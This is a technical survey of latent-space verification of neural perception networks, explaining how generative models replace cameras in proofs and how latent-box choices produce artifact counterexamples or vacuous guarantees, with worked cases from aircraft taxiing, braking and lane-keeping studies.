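# Unrealistic Counterexamples and Vacuous Guarantees in Latent-Space Verification of Perception

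## What a proof over generated images says

Latent-space verification is a method for proving that a neural network that processes camera images gives acceptable outputs. Such a network estimates, for example, a car's distance from an obstacle or an aircraft's position on a taxiway, and a controller brakes or steers based on the estimate. Testing covers a finite list of images, while formal verification aims to prove a statement about every image in an infinite set. Researchers must first define that set, but nobody knows how to do so for camera images. They therefore replace the camera with a second neural network, called a generator, which turns a few numbers into an image. They then prove that the first network gives acceptable outputs for every image the generator can produce while those numbers stay within fixed limits.

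The proof applies to generated images, which may include some that no camera would capture and omit some that a camera would. These two mismatches have quite different consequences, which are easier to understand after seeing how the verification works.

### Why pixels cannot carry the specification

A greyscale picture of 8 × 16 pixels is a list of 128 numbers. To prove something about a set of such pictures, a tool needs the set expressed as constraints on those numbers, typically a lower and an upper limit for each. The set of all images of a runway seen from 3 m off centre is hard to express this way, because the aircraft's position does not determine the value of any single pixel. Cloud, time of day, tyre marks and the distance already rolled down the runway also change the picture, each affecting many pixels together. Limits wide enough to include this view at dusk also admit pictures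 of the runway from 6 m off centre, and even grey static.

Most verification of vision networks avoids the problem by starting from one photograph and letting every pixel vary slightly. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, object that such sets miss the low-dimensional structure of many real effects. A shadow across the tarmac takes only a few numbers to describe (where it falls, how dark it is), yet it darkens a whole block of pixels far beyond any small tolerance. These sets do include random speckle, which is of little use in verification.

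*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) points out that the set of all images with a car 5 metres ahead has no mathematical description, since it depends on the look of the car, the weather and whatever else is on the road. The set of images that a particular generator can produce does have one, because the generator is a known function with known inputs. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) likewise starts from the fact that a camera has no closed-form description, so something that has one must stand in for it.

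In simple scenes, geometry can be enough to map states to images. Estornell and colleagues build such a map from geometric transformations whose effects a tool can bound. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, judge that geometric descriptions work well for runway landing or lane keeping but poorly in unstructured surroundings. The learned generator is the main candidate for those surroundings.

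### One network with four inputs

A generator G can take a state s and latent variables z as input. The state holds physical quantities such as position and heading. The latent variables have no fixed physical meaning and represent everything in the image that the state does not determine. During training, their values come from a fixed probability distribution, the prior, which is usually uniform or Gaussian.

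In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator trains against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell training images from generated ones. A conditional GAN also receives the state as input, so it can generate an image of a runway at 3 m. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), an encoder compresses each training image into latent values and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. Verification uses only the decoder. Toledo, Shriver and colleagues, in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* (2021), report the common view that GANs produce sharper images than VAEs but cover less of the data.

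Next, feed the generator's image straight into the network f under examination. The pair is itself a neural network, f(G(s, z)), in which the pixels have become a hidden layer. The property to prove reads:

for all s in S and all z in Z: f(G(s, z)) is acceptable.

S is a set of states, for instance all positions between 2.9 and 3.1 m off centre. Z is the latent box, with one interval for each latent variable. The acceptable outputs depend on the state s. For example, a position estimate might have to be within half a metre of the true position, which is known because it was an input to the generator. A generator need not take a state as input, however. Toledo and colleagues use generators that take only latent variables, and check requirements that need no true label, such as that a network which classifies a picture as a sneaker must rank "sandal" above "shirt".

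Verification is easier over a generator's inputs than over pixels because there are fewer of them. A verifier is a tool that proves a property for every input in a set, finds a counterexample, or ends without an answer. It typically pushes bounds through the network layer by layer, and these bounds come out too wide. For example, if the tool records only that two intermediate values each lie between 0 and 1, it must allow their difference to be anything from −1 to 1, even if the values are always equal. The result is an over-approximation, a set that contains every possible output and usually some impossible ones. If everything in this set is acceptable, the property is proved. Otherwise the property may still hold, so the tool splits the input region into pieces and tries each one. Halving every input interval once gives 16 pieces for four inputs and 2¹²⁸ for 128 pixels.

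An existing neural network verifier can do all of this if it supports the network's layers, though for large generators it often doesn't. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which all tools read networks and specifications in standard formats. A generator joined to a controller can be written as a single network in such a format, and a latent box as a list of intervals.

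A falsifier only searches for counterexamples, by random sampling or by following gradients towards failure, so a search that finds none proves nothing. It is faster than a verifier, sometimes much faster. In one comparison by Toledo and colleagues, the upper-quartile time to a counterexample was under 1.5 seconds for every falsifier and as long as 1,444.5 seconds for a verifier.

### The taxiing aircraft

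The study that set the pattern is Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. An aircraft taxies at 5 m/s with a camera on its right wing. A network reads each image and estimates two state variables, the distance p from the centreline and the heading error θ, the angle between the aircraft's nose and the runway. A simple law turns the estimates into a steering angle:

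φ = −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂

The hats mark estimates. For an aircraft 3 m off centre and pointing straight ahead, a correct reading gives about 2.2 degrees of steering back towards the middle. In each time step of 0.05 seconds the aircraft then moves according to

p ← p + v Δt sin θ

θ ← θ + (v/L) Δt tan φ

where v is the speed, Δt the time step and L = 5 m the distance between front and back wheels. The controller looks at a new image once a second and holds its steering angle in between.

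To make this tractable, Katz and colleagues shrank colour images of 200 × 360 pixels to greyscale images of 8 × 16. Their generator takes the two state variables and two latent variables, each between −0.8 and 0.8 (a narrower range than in training). They first trained a convolutional GAN on images from the flight simulator X-Plane, then trained a smaller, simpler network to imitate it. According to Akinwande and colleagues, this reduced the number of parameters from 2.76 million to 232,000. The proofs concern the smaller network's images, which approximate the GAN's imitations of simulated camera images.

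Replacing the camera with the generator turns the control loop into what the literature calls a surrogate system. The analysis divides the state space into a grid of 128 × 128 cells. Cai and colleagues, who use the same grid, report that it extends 11 m to either side and 30 degrees either way, so each cell is about 17 cm wide and just under half a degree tall. For each cell, a verifier computes the smallest and largest steering angles that any state in the cell and any latent values in the box can produce. The equations of motion turn that interval into a range of next states, and every cell that the range touches counts as a possible successor. Repeating this for all 16,384 cells produces a map of which cells can lead to which.

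The map can be used to check two properties, P1 and P2. P1 is that the aircraft stays on the runway, with p never beyond 10 m. To check it, one works backwards from the cells over the edge to find every cell that might lead there. All other cells are provably safe. P2 is that the controller steers the aircraft towards the centre. To check it, one starts from all positions within 10 m and all headings within 10 degrees, and follows the successors forward. Katz and colleagues found that the set of reachable cells shrinks to a small region around the centreline and stops changing after 20 seconds. When Cai and colleagues reran the method, the set stopped changing after 22 seconds.

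Not every cell got a proof of P1. On the map of Katz and colleagues the remaining cells appear in red, and red means only that the analysis was inconclusive. It is tempting to read such cells as dangerous, and there is good evidence against doing so. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, repeated the taxi analysis for faster controllers. At one image per second they could verify 90% of the state space, at ten 76%, and at a hundred nothing at all. A faster controller normally steers better. What had grown was the number of steps over which the over-approximation piles up. (Their own method for a controller that acts continuously brings the share back to 84%, though existing verifiers could neither confirm nor refute its local approximations for around 80% of the cells.)

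The same slack affects P2. When Cai and colleagues reran the original method, it ended with 661 reachable cells around the centreline. They reduced this to 240 by treating two control periods as a single calculation, without changing the generator or the controller, so well over half of the original region was an artefact of the calculation.

The clearest case comes from a second system, a car that must brake before it hits a stationary obstacle. Cai and colleagues proved 2,669 of 10,000 cells safe, found failures by simulation in 3,463, and left 3,868 undecided. In 2026 Akinwande and colleagues used 1,043 GPU-hours to decide every cell with the same generator, and proved 6,536 safe. By subtraction, all but one of the undecided cells were safe. These proofs apply to the generated images, and the extra computation did not bring those images any closer to the camera's. On frames held back from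 training, the generator reaches a structural similarity of 0.449, on a scale where 1 means identical. Akinwande and colleagues observe that it gets the average brightness of the scene right but loses its structure.

### Extra images and missing images

The real set is all images that the camera could produce in the intended conditions of use. The generated set is all images that G produces as its inputs range over S and Z. The two sets have to be compared state by state. If a generator is given a state of 3 m but produces a realistic image of the runway as seen from 4 m, and the network correctly estimates 4 m from that image, the verifier will report an error of one metre.

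The sets of generated and real images overlap only partly at best. Some generated images match no real scene (extra images), and some real images have no generated counterpart (missing images). A proof covers the whole generated set, including the extra images. If the network fails on an extra image, no proof is possible, however well the network does on real ones, and the tool may return that image as a counterexample. If the failure comes only from a flaw in the drawing (a generator artifact), the image is an artifact counterexample, or false alarm. If the proof succeeds, it still holds when the extra images are removed, because a statement that is true of every member of a set is true of every member of any subset.

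Missing images have the opposite effect. They cannot block a proof or raise an alarm, because they never enter the calculation. The proof is formally correct, but the network may do anything on the missing images. A correct proof about generated images is a vacuous guarantee if it establishes little or nothing about real ones. An extreme example is a generator that produces only one perfect photograph for each state. The proof becomes much easier to obtain, but it covers only one kind of weather.

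Toledo and colleagues describe the same asymmetry in terms of environment models, which engineers have long used in software verification to represent a program's surroundings. The model must stay inside the set of real inputs for every counterexample to be feasible, and it must contain that set for a proof to carry over. A generator meets both requirements only if it produces exactly the set of real inputs, which a trained network won't do. Widening the latent box so that the proof covers more real inputs therefore tends to produce false alarms, and narrowing it to remove them gives up some of that coverage.

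Toledo and colleagues tested a network that classifies pictures of clothing. None of three verifiers could prove any of 20 requirements over all possible pixel values. With a VAE decoder in front of the network, one of the three proved 25 problems (the experiment ran each requirement five times). Those requirements had failed or stalled on pixel patterns that resemble no garment, and the decoder removed those patterns. The researchers had limited the decoder to two latent variables and 24 hidden neurons so that every verifier could process it. This limit made the proofs possible, but a decoder that small draws only a narrow range of clothes, and the proofs cover only that range. The researchers call for further study of whether the generator models the data faithfully.

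Closed-loop verification also introduces unrealistic sequences of images. In Akinwande and colleagues' formalisation of the surrogate system, the latent variables can take any value in the box at every step, regardless of their previous values. The proof must therefore cover sequences in which the scenery repeatedly changes abruptly from one image to the next, which no taxiing aircraft encounters. Geng and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the latent variables. Because these variables have no physical meaning, their intervals end up wide, and the generated set becomes far larger than the set of images the camera produces. They remove the latent variables, which leaves one image per state. This eliminates the excess images but also omits all variation in light and weather at a given position.

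The generator's four inputs produce at most a four-dimensional surface in the 128-dimensional space of taxi images, and a photograph will almost never lie exactly on it. Nearly every real image is therefore missing in the strict sense. A proof can still carry over to the camera if each real image lies close to some generated image for the same state, and the network's output changes over that distance by less than the proof's margin. A proof about f(G(s, z)) establishes neither condition. Below, a real image counts as missing when no generated image for the same state is close enough in this sense.

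A verifier's two definite results can each fall on either side:

| Result | Relevant to real images | Irrelevant to real images |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | The generated set comes close to every real image in the intended conditions. The network is safe there, whatever extra images the proof also covers. | Vacuous guarantee: real images that matter are missing, and the network may fail on them. |
| Counterexample | The camera could deliver this image or one close to it. The network has a defect worth repairing. | Artifact counterexample: the network fails because of an error in the drawing, and may handle the real scene well. |

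The tool returns the same output in both columns. The taxi proofs of P1 and P2 belong in the top row, but their column depends on the generator, which the verifier does not check. Katz and colleagues tried to determine the column separately by measuring how much of the simulator's variety their generator reproduces. Cai and colleagues concede that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world. In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues still write that no formal guarantee relates their generator to the camera it replaces. The method remains in use. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2026) combines conditional generators with statistical bounds, on the grounds that the relation between a true state and its image is unknown.

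The two entries in the right-hand column also differ in how easy they are to notice. An artifact counterexample is an image, so an engineer can look at it and object, although this is somewhat difficult at 8 × 16 pixels. A vacuous guarantee comes with no image to inspect, and the generator does not produce the images that would expose it, so searching further inside the latent box will not find them.

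## Why a latent box contains implausible images

Some of the implausible images in a generated set come from latent values that the generator rarely or never received in training. Others come from ordinary latent values, because the generator is continuous and must produce intermediate images between one kind of picture and another. Narrowing the latent box can remove images at its edges, along with some realistic variety, but it generally does not remove the intermediate images.

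### How two studies chose the box

Katz and colleagues trained the taxi generator with two latent variables, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. In their initial verification results, they found that the generator often produced images with artifacts for latent values at the edge of that range, so they narrowed both intervals to ±0.8. Making the latent box narrower than the training range is called truncation, and here it keeps 0.8² = 64% of the prior. They checked the effect on recall, using the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce for the same state, and reported no significant loss.

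Rarity in training cannot explain these artifacts, because under a uniform prior values near 0.95 are as common as values near 0.05. The generator may do worse at the edge because points there have training neighbours on only one side, but this is a guess. The same cut would discard more of the prior as latent variables are added, keeping 17% with eight variables and less than 0.1% with 32, since in many dimensions nearly every point is close to some edge.

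A proof over a box chosen after seeing the results is weaker evidence about the camera than a proof over one fixed beforehand, because almost any controller will pass if the box is small enough. The proof is still valid for the box it covers. Katz and colleagues had a respectable reason to cut the box, since the pictures looked wrong, and their recall check does not involve the controller. But they found the bad pictures by studying verification results, which tends to draw attention to places where the controller did badly. Flawed pictures that the controller handled well could easily have stayed in the box, and a genuine failure near the edge would have been removed along with the artifacts. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* maps the safe cells for the smaller box. A map for the full range as well would have shown how much the cut contributed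 to the result.

In the braking study, Cai and colleagues made a far more drastic choice, holding each of their four latent variables within ±0.01. The training prior, given in an appendix, is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each variable. A given variable falls within ±0.01 in 0.8% of draws, and all four do so in about four draws in a billion. The corners of the box lie 0.02 from the origin, while an average draw lies about 1.9 away.

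For each distance to the obstacle, the proofs cover little more than the single image that the generator produces at the centre of its latent space. How much this image changes across the box depends on how steep the generator is there, but it would have to be remarkably steep for intervals 0.02 wide to include the variation in weather and in the other car's appearance. Cai and colleagues list wider latent ranges among the things that need better scalability, so they probably chose a small box to limit computation. A box this small has no outlying corners that could contain implausible images, but it also leaves out many plausible ones, so the study proved its 2,669 cells safe only for a small part of the prior.

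Both papers report their latent range as a plain interval, ±0.8 in one and ±0.01 in the other. These intervals are hard to interpret without comparing them to the prior, relative to which the two boxes differ by a factor of about 160 million.

### Where the draws of a Gaussian prior lie

A Gaussian prior is unbounded, unlike a uniform one, so whoever defines the box must choose where it ends, usually at some number of standard deviations from the mean.

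Suppose a box lets each of eight independent standard normal latent variables range over ±3. A single variable falls in that interval in 99.73% of draws, and all eight do in 0.9973⁸ = 97.9%. This coverage is adequate, but the box also includes points that are extremely unlikely to be drawn. Its corners lie 3 × √8 = 8.5 from the origin, and a draw lands at least that far out about twice in a trillion times. At a corner, all eight variables simultaneously take values that would be unusual for any one of them alone.

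The corners also take up much of the cube. The ball of radius 3, which just touches the cube's faces, contains 65.8% of the draws but only 1.6% of the cube's volume. Points spread evenly over the cube have a mean square of 3²/3 = 3 in each coordinate, so their root-mean-square distance from the origin is √24 ≈ 4.9. Only 0.2% of draws lie farther out than that, so about half of the cube's volume is in a region that was hardly ever sampled during training.

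A verifier does not take probability into account, so a single failure in any of the box's 256 corners blocks the proof. The generator's output in those corners is unpredictable, because its training rewarded good images only for the latent values that were sampled.

Toledo and colleagues would like to verify over a ball of radius c, but existing tools accept only linear constraints, so they use the cube that encloses it. They say that c can be set to contain as much of the distribution as one likes, and that c = 5 means verifying 99.99994% of it. That figure is the probability that a single Gaussian variable lies within five standard deviations of its mean. A ball of radius 5 contains less of the distribution in higher dimensions, because a draw's squared distance from the origin is a sum with one term per variable, so it grows as variables are added. The percentages below are calculated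 from the Gaussian distribution.

| Latent variables | Typical distance of a draw from the origin | Cube, ±3 | Ball, radius 3 | Cube, ±5 | Ball, radius 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 99.9999% | 99.9996% |
| 8 | 2.8 | 97.9% | 65.8% | 99.9995% | 99.84% |
| 32 | 5.7 | 91.7% | 0.002% | 99.998% | 19% |
| 512 | 22.6 | 25% | practically 0 | 99.97% | practically 0 |

The claim is nearly right for the cube, which is what the tools receive, even with 512 latent variables, the number that Toledo and colleagues use for a drone's camera. It is badly wrong for the ball with 32 or more variables. This is harmless in their proofs about clothing, because that decoder has two latent variables and the half-width was 3.

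The percentage also describes the prior, and therefore the generator's own output. It doesn't measure what share of real images the generator can produce.

A latent box that covers more of the prior also includes more implausible points, and with 512 variables this effect is extreme. Nearly all draws from the prior lie between 20 and 25 from the origin, whereas points spread evenly over a cube lie around 39 from it for half-width 3 and around 65 for half-width 5. The cube of half-width 5 contains 99.97% of the draws, but almost all of its points look nothing like a draw. Regions that follow the prior's density avoid the corners, but they need constraints other than plain intervals.

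The generator has no training in these regions, but one experiment gives reason for caution about concluding that its images there are bad. Toledo and colleagues took a decoder with eight latent variables and ran a falsifier in cubes of growing size, from half-width 0.25 to 4. Out of a possible 100 counterexamples (20 requirements, five runs each), the falsifier found 25 at half-width 0.25 and 95 at 1.25. They scored the realism of each counterexample by how well a second, larger VAE could reproduce it. The median score fell from 0.80 at half-width 0.25 to 0.68 at 1.25, then rose to over 0.75 at 4.

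If remote corners were the main source of trouble, the score ought to have kept falling. The score may be a poor measure of realism, but the count of counterexamples supports the same conclusion. The cube of half-width 1.25 contains 15% of the draws, and its corners lie 3.5 from the origin, a distance that 13% of draws exceed. Nearly every run found a failure among these ordinary latent values. Some of these failures may be real defects, since the requirements are demanding and the researchers did not expect the network to satisfy all of them. Others may be implausible images, but their implausibility would have nothing to do with the edge of the box.

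### Pictures between groups

If a road sign at a certain spot reads either 30 or 50, the real images from a car 20 metres away fall into two separate groups. A generator that has learned both groups has a latent point a that gives a 30 and a latent point b that gives a 50. The latent box contains both points, so it also contains the straight line between them. The usual network layers are continuous, so the image changes gradually along this line, and somewhere on it the sign must show a smear that is neither number. The verifier has to prove the property for that image too, even though no camera would produce it.

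A continuous function maps a connected set to a connected set. *Learning Disconnected Manifolds* (Tanielian, Issenhuth et al., 2020) applies this to GANs with a Gaussian prior. Let D be the distance between the two groups of real images, and let L be the generator's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of latent distance. To get from one group to the other, the latent point must move at least D/L, so a strip at least that wide separates the two latent regions that produce good images.

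How much of the prior falls into the strip depends on its shape. A known result, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, implies that a flat strip through the origin is the most economical. For a generator that serves both groups equally, the share of in-between pictures is then at least

2Φ(D / 2L) − 1,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x. With D/L = 0.1 this gives 4% of all draws, and with D/L = 0.5 it gives 20%. More groups mean more borders. Tanielian and colleagues show that the share of realistic pictures falls towards zero as the number of groups grows, and in a two-dimensional toy problem with 25 distant groups it came close to that.

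They also looked for the in-between pictures in trained generators. A generator that produces few of them has to cross the gap quickly, so its output should change fastest there. They ranked generated images by this rate of change (the norm of the generator's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each pixel with respect to each latent variable). The images with the highest rates were digits that resembled both a 0 and a 6, and shoes of impossible shape. Toledo and colleagues report a similar counterexample, a sandal that looks as if it were printed on a shirt.

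Could training simply make the generator steep enough? Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, calculate how steep it would have to be. For data made of two equally large Gaussian clouds of standard deviation σ, whose centres lie a distance m apart, an exact fit requires

L ≥ σ exp(m² / 8σ²).

With σ = 1, the limit is about 7 for m = 4, about 270,000 for m = 10, and roughly 5 × 10²¹ for m = 20. None of the small networks trained on clouds with m = 20 came anywhere near that limit.

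The VAE reproduced both clouds but also filled the space between them. The GAN put little in between but missed part of the data. With its steepness capped at 1, a common way to stabilise training, the GAN produced only one of the clouds. Anyone using these networks for verification must therefore accept either extra images from the VAE or missing ones from the GAN.

Steepness also helps less in verification than in image generation. A steep generator can make the strip between two groups so thin that samples rarely land in it, which is good enough for generating images, but a verifier must cover the strip however thin it is. Steepness makes verification harder because small latent intervals produce wide pixel intervals, so the verifier has to split the box more often.

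Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps, did better in the same experiments. They put almost nothing between the clouds, though for handwritten digits they produced the groups in the wrong proportions. Salmona and colleagues suggest that applying one moderately steep network repeatedly yields a very steep map overall. The argument from connectedness still applies, because they describe the whole process as a chain of continuous maps. A box of noise values therefore still produces a connected set of pictures, in which the in-between ones are rarer but still present. The chain also takes fresh noise at every step. For an image of 28 × 28 pixels and 1,000 steps, it would have about 785,000 input numbers, compared with four in the taxi study.

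Salmona and colleagues consider it an open question how often real camera images fall into separate groups. They note that ordinary generators do well on photographs of faces, which may mean that faces form one connected family. Tanielian and colleagues expect separation for symbols designed to be distinguishable, and for varied object classes such as soap bubbles. In the taxi study, the latent variables mostly represent the aircraft's progress along the runway, which shifts the centreline dashes smoothly through the picture, so there may be no gap to cross. Gaps seem more likely for road signs, signal lights and lane markings, which a driving network must read correctly.

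### What narrowing the box removes, and what it costs

Truncation removes implausible images near the edge of the latent box, but it generally cannot remove those between two groups of realistic images. A smaller box still contains the line between any two of its points, so if it includes a latent point for a sign that reads 30 and one for a sign that reads 50, it also includes the smeared images between them. Removing those images means removing one of the two signs as well, so the proof no longer covers part of the real variety it was meant to cover.

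Truncating the box can even increase the share of implausible images in it. The border between two equally common groups of images that produces the fewest in-between images runs through the origin, where truncated boxes are centred. Suppose the in-between images occupy a strip that extends 0.05 to either side of the origin along one latent variable. The strip takes up 1.7% of the volume of a ±3 box, 5% of a ±1 box, and all of a box of ±0.05 or less. A box as narrow as the one in the braking study would then contain only in-between images. There is no evidence that the braking generator has a border at the origin, but the centre of the latent space is not necessarily where images are most plausible, even though the prior's density is highest there.

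Results from large image generators are consistent with this explanation. The developers of BigGAN, which generates photographs by category, introduced a "truncation trick" that draws latent values from a narrowed Gaussian. Tanielian and colleagues compared it with their own method, which discards the generated images with the highest rate of change. The truncation trick did particularly well on parachutes, a category whose images are much alike. On bubbles and house finches, which vary more, their method could give better results.

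That method also reduces variety. Precision, the share of generated images that fall close to real ones, measures realism, and recall, the share of real images that fall close to generated ones, measures variety. For pictures of clothing, the untouched generator had a precision of 86.3% and a recall of 88.2%. Discarding the fastest-changing 20% of its images raised precision by 3.5 points to 89.8% and lowered recall by 3.3 points to 84.9%, but most of the unrealistic images remained.

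Applying this to verification would not be easy. The latent values to discard form winding borders through the box, so describing them with intervals requires cutting the box into many small pieces. Tanielian and colleagues also estimate the rate of change from ten random nudges per image. That is good enough for sampling, but a proof would need a guaranteed bound on that rate over each piece.

Changing the generator may be more promising. Khayatkhoei, Singh and Elgammal (2018), in *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks*, note that a disconnected set of images requires either a disconnected latent space or a discontinuous generator. They train several generators side by side, each of which can specialise in one group of images, and estimate how many are needed during training. A verifier could check each generator separately, using its own latent box, so that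 no line in a box would lead from one group to another. In the comparison by Tanielian and colleagues, a mixture of this kind reached a precision of 87.4% and a recall of 88.1% on clothing, a small gain in realism with almost no loss of variety. However, each generator needs its own proof, and each box still has corners.

### GCERT's conditions on the latent space

*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) replaces the box with a line segment. Its system, GCERT, checks whether a classifier keeps its answer while one photograph changes in a meaningful way, such as when it rotates, rain sets in, or a face opens its eyes. GCERT starts from the latent point z that reproduces the photograph and follows a single direction s up to a maximum distance δ. The verifier checks every image on the segment from z to z + δs. Unlike a box, a segment has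 no corners, and for generators built from piecewise linear layers it also allows an exact calculation with a moderate amount of computation.

This makes sense only if the segment contains just the intended change, which is often not the case with an untreated generator. Yuan and colleagues note that the path between two views of a face may change the person's gender halfway, and that the path from an image to a copy rotated by 30 degrees may pass through one rotated by 90. They therefore impose two conditions.

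To be independent, each direction must change one property and leave the others alone. One method finds such directions by computing the Jacobian J at z, separating a low-rank part of JᵀJ from noise, and taking the perpendicular directions from a singular value decomposition of that part. For a set of high-resolution face photographs, this gave around 35 usable directions.

Continuity requires that distances between latent points and distances between the corresponding images agree up to a constant factor C:

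(1/C) · ‖z − z′‖ ≤ distance(G(z), G(z′)) ≤ C · ‖z − z′‖.

The left half prevents different latent points from giving the same image, and the right half prevents sudden jumps. To bring this about, they retrain the generator with an additional penalty. It picks two random latent points z₀ and z₁ and a fraction λ, and compares the image at the point λ of the way from z₀ to z₁ with the blend (1 − λ)G(z₀) + λG(z₁). (The published formula has a minus sign in place of this plus, evidently a misprint, since at λ = 0 it would compare an image with its own negative.)

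All 10,000 sampled checks satisfied continuity in tests on rotation, shifting, scaling and shearing. The researchers measured these changes by the smallest rectangle around the object. They had no ground truth for weather and facial expression, so the evidence for those is example pictures. The claim that GCERT's certificates are sound and complete depends on the inequality holding everywhere, which sampled checks and a training penalty don't guarantee.

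The continuity condition tends to worsen the problem of in-between pictures. Its right half limits the generator's steepness to C, which widens the strip between separate groups. The penalty adds to the problem by favoring blends of the pictures generated from z₀ and z₁. Because z₀ and z₁ are random, those pictures will often be unrelated, and their blend will look like a double exposure. The original training objective still counters this effect, so the retrained generator need not produce double exposures. The generators of Tanielian and colleagues produced crosses between a 0 and a 6, although their training data contained no deliberate examples. This is evidence against Yuan and colleagues' argument that unrealistic changes cannot occur because the training data contain no images of an eye turning into a nose.

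GCERT is less exposed to this problem when used for its own purpose, because a small rotation of one photograph is a continuous change in reality too, so a smooth generator is appropriate. But both conditions compare the generator's images only with its latent values, not with real photographs, so a generator could satisfy them perfectly and still draw rotated digits slightly wrong. This complicates GCERT's main comparison, which is with DeepG, an earlier tool that encloses all true rotations with some slack. For rotations of up to 30 degrees, GCERT's pixel intervals were on average 0.075 wide, and DeepG's were 0.120 wide. Part of the difference is DeepG's slack, but part could be true rotations that the generator does not draw, and the two cannot be separated using the widths alone.

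A segment is also not enough to verify a closed-loop controller. An aircraft may meet low sun, a wet surface and fresh tyre marks in the same minute, and separate certificates for each change do not cover the combination. Covering it would require letting all the directions vary at once. Their intervals would have a clearer meaning than those of ordinary latent variables, but they would again span a box, with corners where every property is at its extreme.

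## How the search for failures finds the generator's errors

Any practical latent box contains some implausible images. Even if they are rare, they can account for many of the reported failures, because networks often go wrong on badly drawn images. A falsifier or verifier searches for images on which the network goes wrong, rather than picking them at random.

### Four sources of a reported failure

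Suppose a taxi network must estimate the aircraft's position to within half a metre, and the analysis finds a failure at 3 m off centre. The failure may be a real weakness, in which the generated image realistically shows the runway from 3 m off centre in low sun and the network estimates 4 m. Or the image may contain a texture or mixture of features that no camera would produce, such as a centreline that dissolves into grey blocks. In that case, the error is weak evidence of how the network behaves on a runway.

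The image may also be a good picture of the wrong state, in this case the runway from 4 m. In such a state mismatch, the network correctly reads a mislabeled image. Finally, there may be no failing image, because the 4 m reading lies in the part of the verifier's over-approximation that no image produces. Each source needs a different repair.

| Source of the report | Does a failing image exist? | Is the network wrong about what the image shows? | What needs repair |
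|---|---|---|---|
| Real weakness | Yes | Yes | The network |
| Unrealistic texture or mixture | Yes | Often there is no right answer | The generator or the latent box |
| State mismatch | Only by the requested label | No | The generator |
| Over-approximation | No | There is no image to judge | The analysis |

The generator's error and the network's error can add up. If the generator draws the runway from 3.3 m instead of 3.0 m and the network reads 3.6 m from that picture, each is off by 0.3 m, which the tolerance would allow, but the tool reports an error of 0.6 m.

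### Reports without a failing image

Cai and colleagues found two ways in which the original taxi analysis overestimates the set of reachable states. It combines the largest steering angle found in a grid cell with every state in that cell, even if the angle arises only at one edge, and it rounds the resulting region up to whole cells after every step. From one starting cell, this gave 18 possible successor cells after one control period and 55 after two. Analysing the generator, the controller and the equations of motion together cut these numbers to 13 and 40. Treating two periods as one calculation, with no rounding in between, left 25 cells after the second period.

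The first change alone reduced the final region around the centreline from 661 cells to 383. The second reduced it to 240 but increased computing time from about 51 hours to 3,955.

This slack does no harm in the standard taxi study, because even the 661 cells lie near the centreline, but it produces false alarms once the problem becomes slightly harder. When Cai and colleagues doubled the width and height of the grid cells, the original method could no longer rule out the aircraft leaving the runway at 3 seconds, while the two-period calculation could. With a less thoroughly trained controller, the original method failed at 15 seconds and both improved versions succeeded.

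For the braking system, Cai and colleagues analysed one control period at a time and could not prove any state safe for the convolutional controller running at 20 images per second. This was true even for a car nearly 60 m from the obstacle and moving at no more than 0.3 m/s. Such a car covers at most 1.5 cm in a period of 0.05 seconds, but the grid cells are 0.6 m wide. A car at the edge of its cell crosses into the next one, and the analysis then allows it to be anywhere in that cell, including at the far side. In the analysis, the car can therefore advance a whole cell per period, which amounts to 12 m/s, and reach the obstacle in about 5 seconds.

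Analysing two periods together proved this cell and 383 others safe. The one-period analysis failed completely only for that controller at that speed, since it proved 390 cells safe for a controller built from transformer layers. Slowing the convolutional controller to 5 images per second reduced the undecided share from 38.7% to 3.5% in the three-period analysis, but the slower controller failed in slightly more cells in simulation.

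Over-approximation is the easiest of the four sources to rule out. A tool has found a genuine counterexample only if it can supply a state and a set of latent values (in a closed loop, one set for every step), which anyone can check by feeding them to the generator and running the network on the resulting image.

### Pictures of the wrong state

Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify*, examined a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marking. They collected 10,000 pictures from the driving simulator AirSim, reduced them to 16 × 16 pixels in black and white, and trained a decoder to produce the picture for any given distance and yaw angle (the angle between the car and the line). They then used the solver dReal to try to prove that the network's estimate stays within 0.25 m of the distance given to the decoder. In 208 hours, dReal proved this for 218 of 400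 cells, found counterexamples in 56 and left 126 undecided.

Each counterexample comes with a distance and an angle, and Serrano and colleagues see an advantage in software being able to use these "without human inspection of corresponding generated images". That is safe only if the generated picture shows the line at that distance. Their evidence for the decoder is an average structural similarity of 0.823 to the original pictures, which doesn't measure whether the line is in the right place. If the decoder draws the line 0.3 m too far away, the solver reports a failure even when the perception network estimates the distance in the picture correctly. The counterexamples clustered close to the line at negative yaw angles and around 3 m away at positive ones. The decoder and the perception network learned from the same 10,000 pictures, so either could be inaccurate there. AirSim can render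 the true view for any distance and angle, so rendering the 56 counterexamples again would have shown which network caused the failures.

Latent variables add another way for the generated picture to show the wrong state. In a second experiment, Serrano and colleagues cut a gap of random width into the line in about half of the training pictures and added one latent variable to represent the gap. They trained the decoder as part of a VAE that also received the true state, but this training doesn't restrict the latent variable to representing the gap. If some information about the line's position helps the decoder, training rewards the encoder for including it in the latent variable, and changing the latent value then moves the line. Serrano and colleagues had to limit the encoder's capacity, using hidden layers of only 8 and 2 neurons, to keep the view fixed while the latent value varied.

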